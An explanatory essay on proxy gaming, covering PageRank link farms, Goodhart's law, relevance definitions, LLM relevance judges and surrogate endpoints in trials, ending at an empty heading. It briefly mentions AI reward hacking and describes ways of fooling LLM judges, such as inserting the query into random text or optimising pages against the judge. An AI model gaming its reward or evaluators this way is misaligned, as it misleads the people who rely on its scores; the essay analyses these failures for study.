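# Better measures against proxy gaming: computable definitions versus proxies with more signals

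## What is proxy gaming, and what would a better measure be?

Proxy gaming is raising a score that stands in for something people want, without supplying any more of the thing itself. Web search is one of the best-documented cases. Lawrence Page, Sergey Brin, Rajeev Motwani and Terry Winograd described PageRank, the method on which Page and Brin built Google, in *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998). PageRank orders web pages by the links they receive from other pages. In the 1990s a link was decent evidence of quality, because people mostly linked to pages they found useful. Then site owners noticed that links affected rankings and began making links just to rank higher.

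A searcher wants good pages that are relevant to the query, which is the *target*. PageRank is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the target that someone uses to choose, rank or reward. Links are a *signal*, one measured input to a proxy. A site owner who buys a thousand links raises the site's PageRank without making its pages better or more relevant. When a trained AI system similarly raises its training score without getting better at the intended task, researchers call it reward hacking.

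An obvious response to proxy gaming is to improve the measure. One way is to define a good page so exactly that a program can check for it (a *computable definition*). Another is to keep the proxy and add signals until it becomes hard to manipulate (an *enriched proxy*). Alexandros Marinos, then a doctoral student, compared the two in 2010 and doubted that either was a general solution.

### How PageRank works, and how a link farm beats it

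Imagine someone surfing the web at random. Most of the time this person clicks one of the links on the current page, chosen blindly, and now and then jumps to a page picked at random from the whole web. A page's score is, roughly, the share of time the surfer spends there in the long run. For a page j:

score(j) = c × [sum of score(i) / links(i), over every page i that links to j] + (1 − c) / N

N is the number of pages on the web, and links(i) is the number of links leaving page i. The damping factor c, often set to 0.85, is the chance that the surfer follows a link instead of jumping. A link counts for more when it comes from a page with a high score and few other links.

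The weak spot is the last term. Every page receives (1 − c)/N just for existing, since the surfer might land on it by chance. Anyone who can create pages cheaply can therefore create score, and only has to channel it to one place. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out the best plumbing. A spammer sets up k "boosting" pages that link only to the page the spammer wants people to find. That page links back to the boosting pages, and nothing in the farm links to the outside. The promoted page then scores

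(ck + 1) / ((1 + c)N)

even if no outsider ever links to it. With c at 0.85 and 1,000 boosting pages, that comes to about 460/N. A page with no incoming links scores 0.15/N, so the farm multiplies the score some three thousand times while the reader finds exactly the same page as before. Spammers can also cooperate. If two farms of this size link their promoted pages to each other and drop the links back to the boosting pages, the same equations give each promoted page about 851/N.

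*Web Spam Taxonomy*, by Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, defines spamming as any action meant to boost a page's ranking without improving its true value, which is proxy gaming. Spam farms had once been too expensive for most spammers, the paper reports, but cheap domains and hosting made them very common. It also describes a hand check of sites that the AltaVista search engine had indexed by August 2003. The researchers sorted 31 million sites by PageRank into 20 groups, each holding 5% of the total score, and drew 50 sites from each. Of the 748 they could classify, 135 (18%) were spam. Spam made up almost a fifth of the sample even in the second-highest group, which contained just 665 sites, and nearly half in the ninth and tenth groups.

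People also sold links. A company called Search King ran an advertising network that placed its clients' links on highly ranked sites. It set its charges by a page's PageRank, which anyone could then look up as a number from 1 to 10, according to Pinsent Masons' *Google wins search rankings case*. Google lowered Search King's own ranking, Search King sued, and in January 2003 a federal court in Oklahoma sided with Google. Google conceded that it had lowered the score on purpose, but the court held that a PageRank is an opinion, "inherently subjective in nature", as the attorney Martin Samson recounts in *Search King, Inc. v. Google Technology, Inc*. Page and his co-authors had called a page's importance "an inherently subjective matter" in 1998, before offering to rate pages "objectively and mechanically". Anyone who wants a computable definition of a good page has to deal with that subjectivity.

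Google still counts PageRank among its core ranking systems, though it is much altered and used alongside other signals. Google's spam policies still forbid buying links to improve a ranking, and now also forbid attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search results.

### Goodhart's law

An example with invented numbers shows how a signal loses its value. Suppose 10% of pages are good, and that half of the good pages attract many links, but only 1% of the other pages do. A heavily linked page is then good about 85% of the time. If link farms raise that share of the other pages from 1% to 10%, a heavily linked page is good only about 36% of the time, even though the good pages and their links haven't changed.

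The economist Charles Goodhart, an adviser to the Bank of England, made the general point in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes a wording in which a regularity seen in past data "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", where "target" means the number people aim at, which is the proxy here. Campbell's law, which is related, adds that heavy reliance on a social indicator also distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. Link farms did some of this by filling the web with pages that nobody was meant to read.

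Manheim and Garrabrant separate four ways in which a proxy and its target can come apart:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the target plus some noise, so picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest noise.
- Extremal: the proxy tracks the target in ordinary cases, and the relationship fails at extreme scores.
- Causal: the person using the proxy acts to raise it by a route that bypasses the target, as when a teacher simply changes the grades.
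- Adversarial: someone with other goals exploits the choice of proxy, as link farmers do.

These often occur together. Ranking pages by links would produce regressional error even on a web without spammers, because some mediocre pages get links by luck.

### Goodhart's curse

That luck can push the highest estimate well above the true value of the option chosen. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described what they called the optimizer's curse, and Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces their simplest example. Someone has three options, each worth exactly zero, and estimates the value of each with a method that is right on average and whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. If they choose the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will average 0.85. With ten options the average rises to 1.54.

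The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. The best option's estimate is correct on average, and that option is worth at least as much as the winner. So the winner's estimate is, on average, at least as high as the winner's true worth, and it is higher if there is any chance that the winner is worth less than the best option.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, stressed in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) that the mistake is to believe the winning estimate, and that the choice itself need not be a bad one. That is fair when all the estimates are about equally reliable. When they are not, the choice can go wrong too, because options with less reliable scores are more likely to get extreme ones. Suppose five sound pages are each worth 10 and their scores have errors with a standard deviation of 1, while the scores of five worthless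 pages have errors with a standard deviation of 20. The top-scoring page will be a worthless one about four times in five.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, coined the name Goodhart's curse for the combination of this effect with Goodhart's law. Searching for high scores also selects for the proxy's errors, which can come from random noise or from a mistake in the score's definition that gives something bad a high score. This can happen without anyone intending it, and a wider search finds more such mistakes. The curse is not always ruinous. If the proxy and target are positively correlated and follow a joint bell-shaped distribution, the option with the highest score still has the highest expected target value, but that value tends to be lower than the score suggests.

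### Two proposals from 2010

The idea that better measures come in two kinds developed in two online essays. A pseudonymous writer, blogospheroid, described proxy gaming as a problem in organisations. Superiors want something, G, that they cannot easily specify, so they give their subordinates a simpler proxy, G*, that has so far correlated with G. People who pursue only G* then outcompete those who try to pursue both, and the correlation weakens.

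Blogospheroid's list of better measures included the "balanced scorecard" and extrapolated volition. The balanced scorecard is a management tool that judges performance on several factors at once to make the proxy, G*, harder to spoof. It is still a proxy, only a stronger one. Extrapolated volition is a proposal to work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Its appeal was that a full definition of the goal, G, would make G* unnecessary.

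Marinos distinguished the two approaches, calling the search for a computable definition "purist" and the addition of signals "pragmatic". He allowed that the purist approach might work somewhere, but could not think of an example. He was concerned with quality, relevance and long-term growth, which he called "deeply human". He thought that computing any of them would first require working out what is good. He considered the task difficult but did not prove that it was impossible.

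Marinos objected to the pragmatic approach on economic grounds. He expected that Google could make its rankings harder to game for a while by using records of what users do. This would drive out amateurs, but the top results would still make money and fewer people would be competing for it, so gaming would become more lucrative for serious operators with botnets and networks of hacked sites. How long the added signals would help depends on costs and on how fast each side adapts, and Marinos had no figures for either. He preferred to rely on human discretion, with many people making decisions locally, so that there would be no single large proxy to manipulate.

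He also raised a more unusual possibility, a proxy that is computationally infeasible to fake. A digital signature comes close, because only the holder of a secret key can practically produce it. A valid signature is therefore strong evidence of who signed, as long as the key stays secret and the underlying mathematical assumptions hold. Marinos left open whether similar proxies could be found for other targets. Search engines, for example, have nothing comparable for measuring a page's quality.

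### What "computable" demands

A "computable definition" can fail in more than one way, and Marinos's phrase runs three separate demands together.

Someone has to state the target exactly. "A good page" doesn't meet that requirement, which is where most of his doubt applies. People can often recognise a good page without being able to write down what makes it good, and two readers with different interests may rightly disagree.

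A measure may be defined exactly and still be impossible to compute. One example is the length of the shortest program that would print a given page, a tempting measure of how much non-repetitive content the page holds. Mathematicians have proved that no program can work out this length for every page.

A program that would eventually give the right answer may take too much time or computing power to run. Perfect play in chess is exactly defined and computable in principle, but no computer could examine every possible game. Smith and Winkler, in passages that Ben-Haim reproduces, define the "true value" of an option as what an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would find. They contrast a $50,000 consulting study with the millions that finding the true value might cost. Search engines are also limited in this way, because they have to judge billions of pages, while a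 spammer can spend days on one. Marinos observed that proxies are shortcuts, useful only when we lack processing power or the ability to define the target. Cheaper computing therefore helps only if someone can define the target.

PageRank meets all three requirements. Its formula is exact, a computer can solve it, and Google could do so for the whole web. It is still only a proxy, because it defines a pattern of links. A computable definition helps against gaming only if it defines the right thing, which precision doesn't guarantee.

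### Which failures each remedy could reach

Manheim and Garrabrant regard regressional error as unavoidable with any inexact metric. A correct definition would remove this error if computed in full, but an approximation that takes less computation would bring it back. Adding signals to a proxy can reduce the error but not remove it. Averaging four equally noisy signals with independent errors halves the typical error, and halving it again takes sixteen signals. Errors with a common source do not cancel in this way. For example, a link farm can supply both the links to a page and the descriptive text inside those links.

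They trace extremal error to two sources, which need different remedies. Sometimes the model behind the proxy is too simple, and its flaws show only at high scores. More data and more signals can help with that. At other times, the relationship between the proxy and what it is meant to measure changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in gusts beyond its design limit. Signals chosen because they worked on ordinary pages may not work in such cases. A correct definition would avoid both problems because it does not rely on a correlation observed in ordinary cases.

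In causal and adversarial failures, much depends on who controls the inputs. A site owner can create links more easily than genuine visits from satisfied readers, so adding a signal from readers removes one easy way to game the ranking. But Manheim and Garrabrant note that several metrics together follow "similar dynamics" to one. A search engine must still put its results in a single order, so its engineers have to combine the signals into one score. That score is still a proxy, though it is harder to fake.

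If a program scored by a correct definition, no one could game the scoring itself, but they could still give the program false inputs. Spammers do this with cloaking, where a site sends one page to the search engine's crawler, the program that collects pages for the index, and a different page to human visitors. A flawless test of page quality would score the crawler's copy correctly, but searchers who clicked on the result would see the other page.

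## Can relevance be defined so that a machine can compute it?

Relevance looks easier to define than quality, and researchers in information retrieval, the field that studies search, have been trying to define it since the 1950s. *Relevance* (Mizzaro, 1997) reviews about 160 papers on the subject. One of them gives an exact logical definition, but that definition leaves out much of what makes a page useful. In practice, engineers had people label pages as relevant or not instead of defining relevance. A program can now compute similar labels using a language model, but those labels may not measure relevance.

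### Cooper's logical definition

In 1971 the information scientist William Cooper proposed a definition of relevance based on entailment. A group of sentences entails another sentence if that sentence must be true whenever the whole group is true. The two possible answers to a yes-or-no question can be written as statements, p and not-p. A premise set is a group of stored sentences that entails one of these answers, and it is minimal if removing any sentence would stop it from entailing that answer. A stored sentence is relevant to the question if it belongs to at least one minimal premise set, and a document is relevant if it contains at least one relevant sentence.

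Suppose someone asks "Are sultanas poisonous to dogs?" and the store holds three sentences:

1. Sultanas are dried grapes.
2. All grapes, fresh or dried, are poisonous to dogs.
3. Sultanas are a common ingredient of fruit cake.

Sentences 1 and 2 together entail "yes", and neither does so alone, so both are relevant. All three together also entail "yes", but the first two still do when sentence 3 is removed, so sentence 3 is not relevant. If the premise set did not have to be minimal, any sentence could be added to it and count as relevant.

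This definition works well against keyword stuffing, an old spamming trick. A page that repeats "sultanas dogs poisonous" a hundred times contains no statements, so it entails nothing. The definition also counts sentence 1 as relevant, although that sentence mentions neither dogs nor poison.

But anyone who can add sentences to the store can still cheat. The owner of a fruit cake page could write, "If sultanas are a common ingredient of fruit cake, they are poisonous to dogs." That sentence and sentence 3 together entail "yes", but neither does alone, so the cake page becomes relevant. The definition doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true or whether anyone should believe it. Contradictions cause even more trouble, because in standard logic a contradictory pair entails everything. Two pages that give contradictory opening hours for a shop would form a minimal premise set for the sultana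 question. An engineer could require the premises to be consistent, but a program can't always check that.

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide every case of entailment in first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about "all" and "some". A program can search for a proof and will eventually find one if the entailment holds, but if it doesn't hold, the search may go on forever. This is an obstacle to checking minimality, because the program has to establish that the smaller sets do not entail the answer.

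Undecidability is a worst-case result, though, and a computer would answer the sultana question immediately. Engineers could also restrict the logical language or stop looking for a proof after a second. A bigger difficulty is that few search queries are yes-or-no questions. Logicians can extend the definition to cover "which" questions, but someone who types "best café near me" isn't looking for a proof.

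According to Mizzaro, Cooper distinguished logical relevance from "utility", which also depends on a document's accuracy, credibility, recency and source, and argued that search systems should be evaluated on utility. By that standard, logical relevance is itself a rather narrow proxy for what a searcher wants.

### One query, two searchers

In 1973, Patrick Wilson, a scholar of librarianship, tried to improve on Cooper's definition with what he called situational relevance. It takes into account the searcher's circumstances, goals and stock of information, and it allows probable inferences as well as certain ones. Wilson had pointed out earlier that a document on exactly the right topic may not interest someone who already knows its contents.

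Suppose two people type the sultana question. One owns a dog that has just eaten half a fruit cake, and the other is a veterinary student writing an essay on how grapes harm dogs. Under Cooper's definition, sentences 1 and 2 are relevant for both people. Those sentences help the dog's owner somewhat, but the most useful page might be one with an emergency vet's phone number, which entails neither "yes" nor "no". The student already knew both sentences and wants research on which substance does the damage. Situational relevance can account for both cases.

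A defender of Cooper could reply that these people have different questions and typed the same words. Mizzaro's framework allows for this because it separates the problem a person faces, the need as they perceive it, the request they would put into ordinary language and the query that the system receives. A logical definition might do better if it were applied to the owner's full need ("what should I do in the next hour?"), but the program would have to receive that need as input, and the owner typed only five words.

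Wilson's definition has the same gap. A program could apply it only if someone supplied the searcher's goals and knowledge, which also change during the search. For example, once the searcher has read a page, a copy of it is worthless to them. According to the International Society for Knowledge Organization's encyclopedia entry on Wilson, he wanted writings indexed by their possible use to individuals but saw little hope of it. In 1984, David Ellis described the general problem as a paradox: the closer researchers get to "real" relevance, the less they can measure it.

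Some writers concluded that relevance has no single definition. Saracevic (1996), in *Relevance reconsidered*, found four frameworks in the literature (systems, communication, situational and psychological) and suggested that there is more than one kind of relevance. Robert Fairthorne had warned in 1963 that once relevance depends on the individual, any text is relevant to any request from some point of view. That may be true if we include every imaginable person, but few of the people who actually search for dogs want a cake recipe. People who type the same query have a lot in common, so a search engine can do well by guessing what most of them would accept.

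### Ranking without a definition

The *probability ranking principle*, which Stephen Robertson set out in 1977, turns that guess into a rule that documents should be listed in order of the probability that the searcher will find them relevant. The expected number of relevant documents in the top ten is the sum of their ten probabilities, so it is largest when the top ten are the ten documents most likely to be relevant. This holds whatever "relevant" means, so the system's designers can leave the word undefined and estimate the probability from any signals that predict the searcher's judgment.

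The rule has conditions, which Michael Gordon and Peter Lenk examined in 1991. As Mizzaro summarises them, the scores must be true probabilities, the system must know them with certainty, and the searcher's judgements of different documents must be independent. The last condition often fails. Suppose that 60% of people who search for "jaguar" want the animal and 40% want the car. Every page about the animal has a 0.6 chance of being relevant, and every page about the car has a 0.4 chance. The rule fills all ten places with pages about the animal, which gives an average of six relevant results but leaves 40% of searchers with none. Replacing one of these pages with a page about the car lowers the average to 5.8 but gives every searcher at least one relevant result.

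Even when the conditions hold, someone has to judge whether documents are relevant before anyone can check the estimates. Researchers get these judgements from test collections, which contain a fixed set of documents, a list of search topics and people's labels for which documents are relevant to which topic. The best-known come from TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, which the US standards agency NIST has run since 1992. Competing systems search the same documents, the organisers pool the top results, and an assessor, usually the person who wrote the topic, labels the pool. The test counts a document as relevant only if this assessor labelled it relevant, so unlabelled documents count as irrelevant.

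### How much assessors disagree

In *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, Saracevic (2008) remarks that researchers learned never to use more than one judge after a comparison of two indexing systems reported in 1956. Each system's backers searched the same 15,000 documents for 98 requests and judged the results. The two groups then argued about which documents were relevant and reconsidered each other's choices, but they still agreed on only 30.9%, and the test collapsed.

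*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) reports how much assessors agree about which documents are relevant. For each of 49 topics from the fourth TREC, two more assessors re-judged up to 200 documents that the original assessor had called relevant and 200 called irrelevant. Voorhees measured their *overlap*, the number of documents that all the assessors called relevant divided by the number that at least one did. For example, if two people each pick ten documents and six are the same, their overlap is 6/14, or 43%. The original assessor's overlap with each of the other two was 42% and 49%, and the overlap among all three was 30%. On topics from the sixth TREC, the overlap between assessors at the University of Waterloo and the official assessors was 33%.

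The pairwise overlap figures may be too high. The re-judged sample contained most of the documents that the original assessor had called relevant but few of the rest, so it missed many documents that only the later assessors would have called relevant. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) corrects for this and estimates overlaps of about 30% and 35% for the whole pool.

Yet changing assessors hardly changed how search systems ranked. Voorhees compared the rankings produced by different sets of labels using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average tau was 0.938, so two sets of labels put about 97% of pairs of systems in the same order on average. In *Evaluation*, a set of NIST slides, Voorhees replies to critics that such tests are meant to compare systems, and that disagreement between assessors matters only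 if it changes the comparison.

Human relevance labels work well in a laboratory, where researchers average scores over dozens of topics, which tends to cancel out one assessor's quirks. They work less well for a single query. In one study that Saracevic reviews, four sets of labels gave much the same overall results but noticeably different results for many individual queries. The order of systems can also change when only highly relevant documents count, and assessors who had to name the best page for a topic agreed 34% of the time. The labels are therefore least dependable for what a spammer cares about, which is one page's ranking for one query.

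People agree much more about what is irrelevant than about what is relevant. Nine students who re-judged 5,271 TREC documents rejected 25% of those the official assessors had called relevant, but accepted only 1% of those the assessors had called irrelevant. So relevance is not just a matter of taste, and a program that only had to discard clearly irrelevant pages could be tested against fairly consistent human judgments.

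Comparisons of systems may also become less reliable as engineers build systems to do well on a particular collection. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had eight researchers re-judge a heavily used 2019 TREC collection, with two per topic. Its queries lacked the descriptions that helped earlier assessors, and its passages were about 30 words long. Overlap in the relevance judgments was only 0.15. The system rankings still agreed closely (Kendall's tau was 0.897), but some systems fell sharply under the new labels, including commercial language models and systems trained to copy them.

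Parry and colleagues also scored the human judges as if they were search systems. On a common measure of the top ten results, where 1 is perfect, the judges scored about 0.81 and the leading systems 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored much higher would probably be fitting the original assessors' preferences, so further gains on this test may not help searchers.

### Language models as judges

A *model judge* is a language model that grades outputs in place of a person. For search, its prompt contains the query, a passage and a scale, typically from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant), and the model returns a number. Relevance could be defined exactly by counting a page as relevant if a particular model, with a particular prompt, gives it a 2 or a 3. A machine could compute this at modest cost. In mid-2024, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues paid $2.63 to label about 4,200 passages with Meta's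 LLaMA 3 70B and $29.49 with OpenAI's GPT-4 (*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, 2025).

Whether this defines the right thing depends first on how well the labels match people's. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) cites work by Paul Thomas and colleagues in which a model performed about as well as TREC assessors and much better than crowd workers. Thomas's team chose the prompt using feedback from real searchers, which is closer to the target than a third party's opinion. Alaofi and colleagues compared nine models with NIST's assessors. On yes-or-no labels, most of the larger models agreed with the assessors about as well as people in earlier studies had agreed with each other. The best model, GPT-4o, gave the same label as the assessors 79% of the time.

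Model and human labels agree less on finer grades of relevance. *TRUE* (2025) reports a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.20 to 0.45, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two sets of labels still produce similar rankings of search systems. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites rank correlations (Kendall's tau) of 0.8 and higher, though *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* notes that the match is weaker on individual topics. Voorhees found a similar pattern when comparing labels from different people, and researchers accepted it then.

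Model judges have other advantages. Human assessors often become stricter after seeing an excellent document, whereas a model can label each passage separately. A prompt can also describe the searcher's situation. If it included the fact that the dog ate the cake ten minutes ago, a capable model would probably rate a passage about emergency vets above one about the chemistry of grapes. Wilson's situational relevance looks much more achievable with such a judge, although the search engine still needs information about the searcher's situation.

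However, a high tau is weak evidence that any particular label is right. In 2001, Ian Soboroff and colleagues assigned relevance labels to pooled documents at random, and the resulting ranking of systems still correlated moderately with the one based on human labels. Soboroff's *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) advises against using models to create the labels for TREC-style evaluations.

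Models also tend to err in the same direction, grading passages as more relevant than human assessors do. NIST's assessors labelled 33% of the passages in Alaofi's study relevant. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o labelled 32% relevant, but Claude 3 Opus labelled 61% and Cohere's Command-R+ 84%. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models from different developers. These gave 45% to 67% of passages a higher grade than the human assessor had, and only 5% to 12% a lower one. Averaging over many topics can't remove a bias that a model has on all of them.

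### Fooling a model judge

In Alaofi's study, the passages that models wrongly called relevant often contained the words of the query. To test whether those words alone were enough, the researchers made passages of 100 random words, inserted the query at a random point and asked each model for a grade. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 gave about 26% of these passages a 3, meaning perfectly relevant. More detailed prompts made the error rarer, and GPT-4o mostly avoided it. The models overrated real but irrelevant passages more often, though they usually gave them a 1 rather than a 3.

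The team also tried opening a passage with the claim that it was dedicated to the query and contained the exact answer. For all but one of the large models, this had no effect when the rest of the passage was random words and caused only small errors when the rest was a real passage. Agreement with people did not reliably predict which judges were hard to fool. Judges using the simplest prompt agreed well with people but were among the easiest to fool.

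Yu and colleagues tested the effects of words and meaning separately by adding one sentence to the start of irrelevant passages. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version began with a real answer that avoided both words, saying that these orange cyprinids get bigger throughout their lives. Another began with a sentence that listed "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of grouped words, and a third began with the query itself. Most models gave the version with the real answer a 1 or a 2 and seldom a 3. Google's Gemma graded the word list about as highly as the real answer, and it usually gave a 3 when the passage began with the query. Alibaba's Qwen mostly gave the word list a 0, and both Qwen and Mistral's model were fairly resistant to the added query. Shortening a passage also lowered its grade, even when the meaning stayed the same.

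These percentages are for models from 2023 and 2024 and a few small ones from 2025. Much stronger models now exist, and crude keyword stuffing probably works on few of them. Alaofi's team points out that people are susceptible to matching words too. The lasting difference between human and model judges is that a spammer can't test pages on NIST's assessor but can often run the same model as the judge, or a similar one. At the prices Alaofi's team paid for LLaMA, grading 10,000 versions of a page would cost about $6. Keeping the version with the highest grade would select for the judge's mistakes as well as for relevance, which is an example of Goodhart's curse.

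### When one model ranks and grades

Language models now rank search results as well as judge them. Yu and colleagues warn that if the same kind of model does both jobs, the evaluation becomes circular, because it can't separate real improvements from the model's biases.

A search engine that ranks pages with the same model that judges them can outscore a better engine. Suppose people would call ten of 100 pages relevant, and the model labels 15 relevant, eight of them correctly. Engine A ranks pages with this model and fills its top ten from the 15. Engine B uses another method and finds all ten pages that people want. When the model grades the results, A scores ten out of ten and B scores eight, though people would find only about five of A's results relevant. Tuning B against the same judge would make its results more like A's. Developers who use model judges as a training reward run a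 similar risk.

Using a different model as the judge helps only where the two models make different mistakes, and all four models that Yu's team tested were too generous. Human labels withheld from both models would expose the problem directly, but they cost more. *LLMs as Assessors* proposes that the model label the cases it is confident about and people label the rest. This works only if the model's confidence drops when it is wrong. On yes-or-no labels, each model in Yu's study averaged above 95% confidence on both right and wrong answers, so people would probably never have seen most of the mistakes.

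## Can long-term value be computed from what is measurable today?

Marinos named long-term growth, along with relevance and quality, as something a program could not easily compute. Many long-term outcomes are easier to define than relevance. "Alive five years after a heart attack" and "total earnings by age 60" are exact, and a program could compute either from the right records. But those records don't exist yet when a doctor has to choose a drug or a government has to choose a school programme, so they have to predict the outcome from an early measurement, called a *surrogate*.

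These predictions can be accurate when a new intervention works in the same way as the earlier ones they are based on. They are least reliable when someone chooses the intervention because it moves the surrogate.

### Prentice's criterion

In the 1980s, medical researchers often defined a surrogate as something that correlates well with the outcome. The biostatistician Ross Prentice thought this was too weak. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that a measurement is a surrogate only if a test for "no difference between the treatments" on that measurement is also a valid test for no difference in the true outcome. In practice, the surrogate has to carry some information about the outcome, and it also has to satisfy this equation:

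risk of death, given the surrogate's history and the treatment = risk of death, given the surrogate's history

Once we know how a patient's surrogate has changed, knowing which treatment they had should not improve our estimate of their risk. Suppose tumour shrinkage is the surrogate in a trial of two cancer drugs. To pass this test, patients whose tumours have disappeared must face the same risk of death whichever drug they took. If one of the drugs also damages the heart, the risks differ and tumour shrinkage fails.

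A surrogate can therefore be valid for some treatments and not for others. In Prentice's example, records of how much people smoke might be enough to compare two courses that teach people to quit, because the courses prevent lung cancer by reducing smoking. But they would be useless for testing a pill meant to prevent lung cancer in some other way.

### The heart drugs that passed on the surrogate

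The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a famous case of a surrogate failing. Some people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that these beats were associated with an almost fourfold risk of death from heart problems. Three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) suppressed the beats, and US regulators approved them for patients with severe arrhythmias. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although no trial had tested whether they prevented deaths.

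CAST enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient while a portable recorder counted the beats. By March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 people, and a drug had suppressed the arrhythmia in 1,727 of them, as *Preliminary report* (1989) describes. Only those patients entered the main trial, where they received either an active drug or a placebo at random. The researchers soon stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying. These are the final counts for those two drugs, after an average of ten months:

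| | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate. Anyone who thought the extra beats caused the fourfold risk would have expected the drugs to cut the rate from 3.5% to about 1%. The result is hard to dismiss, because every patient in the trial had already responded to a drug on the surrogate measure. The researchers could not explain why the drugs killed people.

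Fleming and DeMets describe several ways this can happen. The surrogate may be only a symptom, so that removing it leaves the cause of the disease in place. The disease may also kill in several ways, only one of which the treatment blocks. They considered the treatment's unintended effects the most important explanation. They cite an analysis of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, which reduced cholesterol by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%. But deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. In a Scandinavian trial of simvastatin, however, cholesterol fell by 25% and total deaths by 30%. Lower cholesterol was therefore accompanied by lower overall mortality with simvastatin but not with the earlier treatments as a group, as Prentice's warning about treatments would lead us to expect.

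### The surrogate index

One response to a weak surrogate is to use several. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, worked out how to combine early measurements into one prediction. Their method needs two sets of data. The first comes from an experiment and records who received the treatment, along with their early measurements (S) and their background (X), such as age and education. The second is a set of older records that contains the same measurements and the long-term outcome (Y), but need not say who was treated. The surrogate index is the average outcome of people in the older records who had a given set of measurements and a given background:

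index(s, x) = average of Y among people in the older records with S = s and X = x

The researcher calculates this number for everyone in the experiment. If the treatment was assigned at random, its estimated long-term effect is the average index in the treated group minus the average index in the control group. For that estimate to be right, three assumptions have to hold:

- Unconfoundedness: treated and untreated people do not differ in other ways that matter, once the researcher accounts for their background. Random assignment guarantees this.
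- Surrogacy: the treatment affects the outcome only through the early measurements. This is Prentice's criterion.
- Comparability: people with the same measurements and background have the same average outcome in the experiment as in the older records. (The formal version requires the whole spread of outcomes to match.)

In this example with invented numbers, a government tests smaller classes and wants to know how they will affect pupils' yearly earnings at 30. In older records, each extra point in maths goes with $200 more a year and each extra point in reading with $100 more. The small classes raise maths scores by 3 points and reading scores by 4. The predicted gain is 3 × $200 + 4 × $100 = $1,000 a year.

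If small classes also teach children to work together, and this adds $500 a year without affecting test scores, surrogacy fails and the true gain is $1,500. If the teachers raised scores by drilling pupils on old test papers, comparability fails because a point in maths represents less mathematics than it did in the older records, and the true gain might be close to zero. The government would see the same scores in every case. Athey and colleagues prove that the two data sets can never refute the three assumptions together, so checking them requires further data, such as the long-term outcomes of some people in the experiment.

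### A test on job training

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. Riverside had 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in a control group, with employment records for the next nine years. The programme raised the average employment rate over those years by 6.4 percentage points. Without using this result, the team tried to recover it from Riverside's early records, with 13,725 people at three other sites as the older data.

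The effect was large at first and then faded. Averaging the first six quarters would have given a gain of 11.7 points. The surrogate index, computed from the same six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare data, gave 6.1, because people at the other sites who found work early had often lost it later.

Three details weaken this impressive result. The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, so about two of the 6.4 points were already in the data. The researchers could tell that six quarters were enough only because they knew the nine-year result. The index gave 1.1 points with one quarter of data and 4.7 with four. The comparability assumption also failed a direct test, although Riverside differed from the other sites by only about one point. The estimate depended mostly on the surrogacy assumption. When the team dropped it and kept the others, the six-quarter data were consistent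 with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies of the same kind of programme. The library would help most with programmes similar to those already studied.

### Choosing an intervention for its effect on the surrogate

An index is fitted to data from a period when the surrogate moved for its usual reasons. Someone trying to raise the surrogate may use methods that were rare or unknown in that period. Athey and colleagues give the example of an online advertisement. Suppose one visitor in 20 buys a $40 item after clicking on an informative advert, so a click is worth $2 in sales. A misleading headline then brings in 1,000 extra clicks from people with no interest in the item. An index based on clicks predicts $2,000 in extra sales, but the actual figure is zero.

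Adding a second surrogate, time spent on the site, would probably reveal the difference, since people who feel misled tend to leave quickly. Athey and colleagues recommend using several surrogates partly for this reason, and they expect the same approach to reduce problems with teaching to the test. The approach stops working once someone finds a way to keep visitors on the site without interesting them in the item.

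Goodhart's curse applies here too. A team that tries 100 adverts and keeps the one with the most clicks may unintentionally choose a misleading one. The makers of encainide and flecainide were in a similar position. Their drugs were very good at suppressing extra heartbeats, and regulators had approved them on that evidence.

### What online platforms have found

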